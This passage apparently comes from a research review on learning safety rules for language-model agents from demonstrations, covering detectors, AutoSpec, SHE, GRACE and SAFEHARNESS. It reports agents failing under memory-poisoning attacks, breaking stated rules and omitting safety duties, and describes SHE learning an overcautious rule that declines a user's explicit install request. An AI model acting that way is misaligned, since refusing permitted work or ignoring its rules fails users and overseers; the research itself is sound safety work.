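$$s(x)=\sum_{j\in M}\big|z_j(x)-\mu_j\big| ,$$

where $z_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$, $\mu_j$ is its average in the cluster, and $M$ contains the features that are most often active in safe text. A score above a chosen threshold marks the text as unsafe.

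On the five larger models, the simpler method scored a random unsafe text higher than a random safe one 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 97% to 99% for a classifier trained on unsafe examples. The gap is wider at a useful threshold, one that wrongly flags 5% of safe texts. At that threshold, the simpler method caught 26% to 68% of unsafe texts, while the trained classifier caught 91% to 96%.

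Unfamiliar harmless text caused more serious errors. When Chen and colleagues added two new harmless types of text to the test, the chance that an unsafe text outscored a harmless one fell to between 27% and 75%. On three of the six models it was below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Adjusting the scores for each cluster raised it to at least 96%, but required 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. They also note that safe data alone cannot show how well a detector will separate safe from unsafe text, because this depends on what the unsafe text looks like.

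Like SafeQIL's second network, these detectors measure familiarity rather than danger. A detector trained on the customer-service conversations might be as likely to flag a question about lighthouses as a disclosed address.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to infer a language model's constraints from the high-reward answers that safe demonstrators avoid. Because the dynamics are known, such answers should be easy to find. A learner could generate alternative answers to the same request, keep those with a higher reward than the demonstrator's answer, and treat them as probably forbidden. Zhang and colleagues do much the same with altered robot movements.

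The reward is the main obstacle. Reward models often learn from people who already prefer safe answers, so harmful answers get low scores. Those low scores are enough to explain why harmful answers are missing from the demonstrations, so the learner has no reason to infer a constraint. It would need a reward that measures only helpfulness. Safe RLHF comes closer to this by learning a separate reward and cost from people's judgements. But Lin and Brown object that, like inverse constraint learning, it needs the task to be separated from safety already. There is also less need to infer the constraint from what demonstrators avoid if people have already labelled which answers are harmful.

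## Whether safety rules can be inferred from the records of tool-using agents

A tool-using agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files or operate other software. Its log of commands and results is a trajectory much like a robot's. The log can also record which files and tools were available, so a learner can work out which actions a careful demonstrator could have taken but didn't.

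### One record and three rules

Suppose a user asks a demonstrator to free 40 GB of disk space. The demonstrator lists the largest files and finds backups and caches. Caches are temporary copies that programs can rebuild. One command would delete a 60 GB backup, but the demonstrator uses three to delete 45 GB of caches and leaves the backups alone.

If the task reward is −1 per command, deleting the backup scores two points more. In the earlier likelihood model with $\beta=1$, an unconstrained agent would delete it in 88% of runs, so two such records are enough for 20-to-1 evidence of some rule. They don't show which rule it is. At least three fit:

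- Never delete backups.
- Delete only caches.
- Ask before deleting anything permanent.

The last rule fits because programs can rebuild caches, so the demonstrator had nothing to ask about. To choose between the rules, the learner needs a new situation. Suppose the ordinary caches are now too small to free enough space, but deleting one other item would.

| Item | Never delete backups | Delete only caches | Ask before deleting anything permanent |
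|---|---|---|---|
| Installer that the user can download again | Delete | Leave | Delete |
| Backup with a second copy elsewhere | Leave | Leave | Delete |
| Cache that contains unsaved drafts | Delete | Delete | Ask |
| Only copy of a video project | Delete | Leave | Ask |

The video project is the most useful test because each rule leads to a different action. If the demonstrator deletes it without asking, only "never delete backups" is still possible. If the demonstrator asks, gets permission and deletes it, "delete only caches" is wrong. "Never delete backups" is still possible, but a demonstrator who followed only that rule would have had no reason to ask. If the demonstrator leaves the project alone and reports a shortage of space, "delete only caches" is the best explanation.

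Other rules would remain possible, such as "Never delete a file larger than 50 GB", which also fits the original record. The further demonstrations should therefore include small backups and large caches.

### Rules revised from labelled records

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from expert-written safety rules and revises them using 291 records labelled safe or unsafe. Of these, 191 are from agents that run Python code and 100 are from simulated household robots. The 91 unsafe code records come from an existing benchmark of risky code, and a language model generated the other 100, which are harmless but resemble the unsafe ones.

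The rules combine predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as whether a command deletes files. Each round has four steps:

1. Apply the current rules and collect the false alarms and the unsafe records that the rules missed.
2. Use inductive logic programming, a method that searches for short logical rules that fit examples, to find the smallest combination of predicates that is true of the missed records but not of the false alarms.
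3. Use these predicates to propose edits, such as a new condition, an exception or an additional rule.
4. Keep the edit with the best F1 score, or stop if none improves the current rules.

One of their illustrations is close to the disk-space example. The original rule blocks every destructive file operation. After false alarms on temporary files, the algorithm adds an exception. It then finds that the rule misses some deletions by `rmtree`, a Python function that removes whole folders, and adds a branch to block it. For an action $e$, the final rule is

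$$\big(\text{destructive}(e)\wedge\neg\,\text{temporary}(e)\big)\vee\text{rmtree}(e).$$

The exception does not cover the new branch, so the rule would stop an agent from using `rmtree` to clear a cache folder unless a later round corrects the rule with a record of such a harmless deletion.

On the code records, the F1 score rose from 0.70 for the experts' rules to 0.98, and false alarms fell from 31 to 2. On the household records, it rose from 0.49 to 0.93, and missed unsafe records fell from 35 to 3. Ma and colleagues describe both results as held-out. However, 35 misses and the reported recall of 0.327 imply that the household evaluation used 52 unsafe records, which is all the unsafe household records in the dataset.

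Their separate test on unseen tasks is better evidence. They learned rules from a random 70% of the records and tested them on the other 30%. For code, the F1 score was 0.957 and the rules missed 8% of the unsafe records. For household tasks, the F1 score was 0.842 and the rules missed 11%. A random split puts similar hazards in both parts, so even this test does not show how well the rules would work on a new kind of hazard.

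AutoSpec needs unsafe examples. With only safe records, it would find false alarms but no missed dangers, so it could only loosen the experts' rules. It could not infer from the disk-space record that backups are off limits.

### Safeguards learned from an agent's own failures

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) also uses unsafe examples, but the agent produces them itself. The method revises the agent's harness, the software around the model that manages its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. In each round, the agent attempts 15 tasks under normal conditions and under five kinds of attack, such as false entries in its memory. Another language model diagnoses the failures and edits the harness's system prompt, rule list, store of past failures or tool permissions. The method keeps a change only if it improves safety without reducing the amount of useful work the agent does.

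The final test used 185 other tasks from the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time with no defence, 8.6% with the harness's initial safeguards and 5.5% with the learned ones. The initial safeguards account for most of the reduction. Learning did more to increase useful work under attack, which rose from 33.5% to 47.6%.

The safeguards also helped on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests that was not used in the learning. The average harm score fell from 19.8% with the initial safeguards to 9.8%. Qu and colleagues then gave the same safeguards to three other language models, and all three were safer than with no defence. This is good evidence that written safeguards can transfer between agents. However, GPT-5.5 both edited the safeguards and judged the main benchmark, so some of the improvement there may reflect its own standards.

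SHE is further from inference by avoidance than AutoSpec is, because it has no careful demonstrator. An evaluator decides which runs are unsafe, so the learned rules follow the evaluator's standard.

### Reward code from successful demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, come closest in their use of demonstrations, but they infer what the task is rather than what is forbidden. A language model reads successful demonstrations and writes several Python functions that give each state a reward. It then repeatedly rewrites the better functions after seeing states that they scored badly. The search favours a reward function $r$ with a high value of

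$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log D_r(s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{negatives}}\big[\log(1-D_r(s))\big],\qquad D_r(s)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)} .$$

$D_r(s)$ is the estimated probability that state $s$ comes from a demonstration, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in that state. If $\pi(a\mid s)=0.5$, a reward of 2 gives $D_r(s)=0.94$ and a reward of −2 gives $D_r(s)=0.21$.

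For three tasks in a phone's Clock app, Sapora and colleagues used 12 demonstrations of setting a timer, eight of pausing a stopwatch and eight of starting one. They kept a fifth of the recordings for testing, and the learned code separated the successes from the negative examples perfectly. This was fairly easy because the negative examples, about 800 in total, all came from other apps such as the calculator, and code that only recognised the Clock app would do well.

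The maze tasks were a harder test because the researchers also trained agents on the learned rewards. With eight demonstrations per task, an agent trained on one learned reward function for many tasks succeeded in 92% of episodes, compared with 95% for the true reward. An older neural method achieved 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task. On a newly invented task, opening a matching door, the agent succeeded in only 35% of episodes with the learned reward, compared with 79% with the true reward. The learned code had classified the maze recordings perfectly, so accurate classification does not guarantee a good reward for training.

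GRACE needs no unsafe examples. Its negative examples are random behaviour, recordings from other apps or, in the robot tasks, the learner's own runs. Random behaviour would teach little about safety. An agent that typed random commands would rarely free 40 GB, so code could distinguish it from the demonstrator just by checking the free space. To infer a rule about backups, the learner needs negative examples in which an agent completes the task by deleting a backup.

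### Which assumptions hold for these agents

A task reward without a safety term is easier to find for tool use than for conversation, because many computer tasks have automatic tests. For example, *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests separately whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. The test of whether the code works could serve as the task reward.

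A simple score still leaves out much of what the user wants. If the user does not care how many commands the agent runs, deleting the backup and clearing the caches are equally good, and the learner needs five records instead of two to reach 20-to-1 evidence for a rule. If the reward already includes the value of the backups, there may be no rule left to infer, as with reward models that already penalise harmful answers.

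Careful demonstrators are harder to find. There are many records of agents at work, but in one SusVibes sample, 81% of the runs in which the model GLM-5.3 produced working code failed the security tests. A learner that treated these runs as safe demonstrations would infer that insecure code is allowed. People may be more careful, but they can overlook shortcuts. A log can show whether they knew about one. For example, if a demonstrator listed the backups and their sizes before clearing the caches, they knew about the backups when they chose to clear the caches.

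Tool-using agents have their clearest advantage over robots in generating alternatives. An engineer can copy the disk into an isolated test environment, have a language model propose other plans, run them there, and keep those that free enough space with fewer commands. This gives the actual results, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to predict the outcomes of their altered robot movements. Emails, payments and shared databases are harder to copy because other people and systems respond to them.

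The model that proposes the alternatives can also introduce a bias. If its training makes it avoid harmful actions, it may never propose deleting a backup, and the learner would lack the alternative it needs to infer the rule. A simple program that lists every possible deletion might therefore work better.

The last assumption is that the learner describes states in terms that carry over to new situations. A ban on deleting one particular file path is useless on another computer. AutoSpec has 16 to 24 predicates per domain, and its search can only combine these. Without a predicate for whether a user can restore a file, it could not find the rule "ask before permanently deleting anything", however much data it had.

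Rules written in ordinary language are less restricted, but an agent still has to recognise when they apply. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a library of 93 reusable safety rules for robots that handle objects on a table. They trained a small model on 50 scenes in which people had marked the applicable rules, then tested it on 50 new scenes with three tasks each. The model found 37% of the rules that applied, and 40% of the rules it chose were correct. It selected exactly the right set in four of the 150 cases. A method that chose the rules whose wording was most similar to the task and scene found 24% of the applicable rules and never selected exactly the right set.

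The experiment tests only the use of known rules in new places, because the researchers did not infer the rules from demonstrations. Checking a finished plan may be easier. In another test by Wu and colleagues, fine-tuned models correctly judged 90% to 98% of plans in 30 unseen scenes.

### Duties as well as prohibitions

Some safety rules require an action instead of forbidding one. For example, an agent may need a secret key for its work but have to delete it before finishing. Feng and colleagues use the term "obligation" for a required safety action that the agent has not performed. According to labels assigned by another language model, 57% of GLM-5.3's runs in the SusVibes sample left at least one obligation unfulfilled, while 30% contained a forbidden action. In one example, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website and passed the functional tests, but it never made the server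 reject expired sessions.

A learner that considers only the actions a demonstrator avoids can't discover such a duty, because the evidence is an extra action that the demonstrator performs. The learner must instead compare whole runs. A run that doesn't delete the key is one command shorter, so an unconstrained agent with $\beta=1$ would choose it 73% of the time. Three demonstrations that include the deletion are therefore enough for 20-to-1 evidence of a rule. The learner can write the rule as a prohibition, "do not finish while the key is still there", but only if its state description includes whether the key exists.

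The rule "ask before deleting anything permanent" has the same structure, because it forbids the deletion until the user has agreed. Cho and colleagues' temporal-logic method can express such rules for robots. However, a learner could also mistake any habitual extra step for a duty. If an administrator always lists the folder one last time after a clean-up, the learner will find the same kind of evidence for that step as for deleting the key. Records from several administrators would help, unless the administrators share the habit.

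Current models also have difficulty recognising when an agent has omitted a required action. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 240 agent runs, half of which contain such omissions. The best of 14 existing models found 49% of the omitted actions. A model they trained on 40,000 synthetic examples found 58%. These examples were labelled with the omitted actions, so the model did not have to infer them from careful demonstrators.

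### What a language model already knows

A language model is trained on a lot of text about backups, caches and passwords, so it can rank the candidate rules before it is given any demonstrations. This could greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose it gives "never delete backups" a probability of 80%, "ask before deleting anything permanent" 15% and "delete only caches" 5%. The original disk-space record doesn't change these probabilities, because all three rules predict it equally well.

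Now the demonstrator asks about the video project. Suppose someone who follows the asking rule would do this 90% of the time, and anyone else 5%. This single record raises the probability of the asking rule from 15% to 76%. If the model had started the rule at 1%, its probability would be only 15% after one such record and 77% after two. A poor ranking therefore means some extra demonstrations are needed, but a rule that the model never proposes starts at zero, and no demonstration can raise it.

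Sapora and colleagues suggest that language models' prior knowledge explains why GRACE needs so few demonstrations. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such knowledge without any demonstrations. It asks a language model to act as a safety expert and write three to five constraints for each task, such as not deleting protected files, then searches for useful actions that satisfy them. In simulated tool-use tasks, GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 22% to 7%, while its helpfulness score fell only from 7.57 to 7.28. All the models tested are now old, and another model judged the safety of the runs.

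A model may not use this kind of knowledge unless something prompts it to. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon et al., 2026) tested ten language models on 25 simulated household tasks with safety requirements, such as closing the refrigerator after putting food inside. When the instructions left out the requirements, nine models never met them, and the tenth did so in 1.3% of attempts. Including them raised the best result with the same agent design to 28%. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and many failures may have had little to do with safety knowledge, because the robot also had to search for objects and work with one arm. Still, the results are a reason to ask a model for the relevant rules instead of assuming that it will apply them.

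The main objection to relying on prior knowledge is that the model may supply a rule the demonstrator never followed. In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app to their phone. The safety target for this task allows the agent to recommend apps but not to install them. After a failed run, SHE learned to give recommendations and leave the installation to the user. This may be a sensible default for a new agent, but the user had explicitly asked for a download, and no demonstrator had refused one.

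In the disk example, a language model might also report a rule against deleting backups because many guides warn against it, even if this administrator deletes old backups every month. An engineer can check for this by running the learner without the demonstrations, or with records in which the administrator does delete backups. If it returns the same rule each time, the rule comes from the model's prior knowledge. It may still be a good rule, but the demonstrations are not evidence for it.

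Prior knowledge is therefore most useful for suggesting candidate rules and finding situations, like the video project, in which those rules lead to different actions. The demonstrator's choices can then show which rule fits. If a mistake could destroy the only copy of something, it also makes sense to keep a cautious rule that the model suggested until there is evidence against it. The user should be told that this rule is a default and not something the demonstrator taught.

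### Inferring a rule and obeying it

An agent may know the correct rule and still break it. In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that control robot arms by writing programs. In each of 32 simulated tasks, the prompt included an instruction not to touch an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra, with a library of stored skills, avoided moving the obstacle in only 34.4% of episodes. The agents identified the obstacle and repeated the instruction in their reasoning, but then planned a path through the obstacle.

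The stored skills were part of the problem because they came from scenes without obstacles and the agent reused them unchanged. The agent considered the constraint mainly when it had no stored skill to use and had to plan a new movement. When the obstacle was right beside the target, the agent avoided a collision in only 19.4% of episodes.

Xu and colleagues then added tools that check each route against the obstacle's position before the arm moves and choose a safer angle for grasping. Collision avoidance rose to 91.9%, and task success from 50.0% to 81.2%. The agent did not need to learn a new rule, since the rule was already in the prompt.

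For the disk-space agent, the equivalent would be a program that checks every deletion before it happens. Such a program enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a correct one. If the learner had inferred the rule "delete only caches", the program would always block the agent from removing an old installer, even if the agent had interpreted the request correctly.

Researchers therefore need to test inference and obedience separately. To test inference, they can ask the learner what an agent may do with each item in the table above and compare its answers with the demonstrator's. To test obedience, they can give the agent the correct rule and count how often the agent breaks it. A single violation rate combines both kinds of failure, so an engineer who sees only that number can't tell whether to collect more demonstrations or build a better check.
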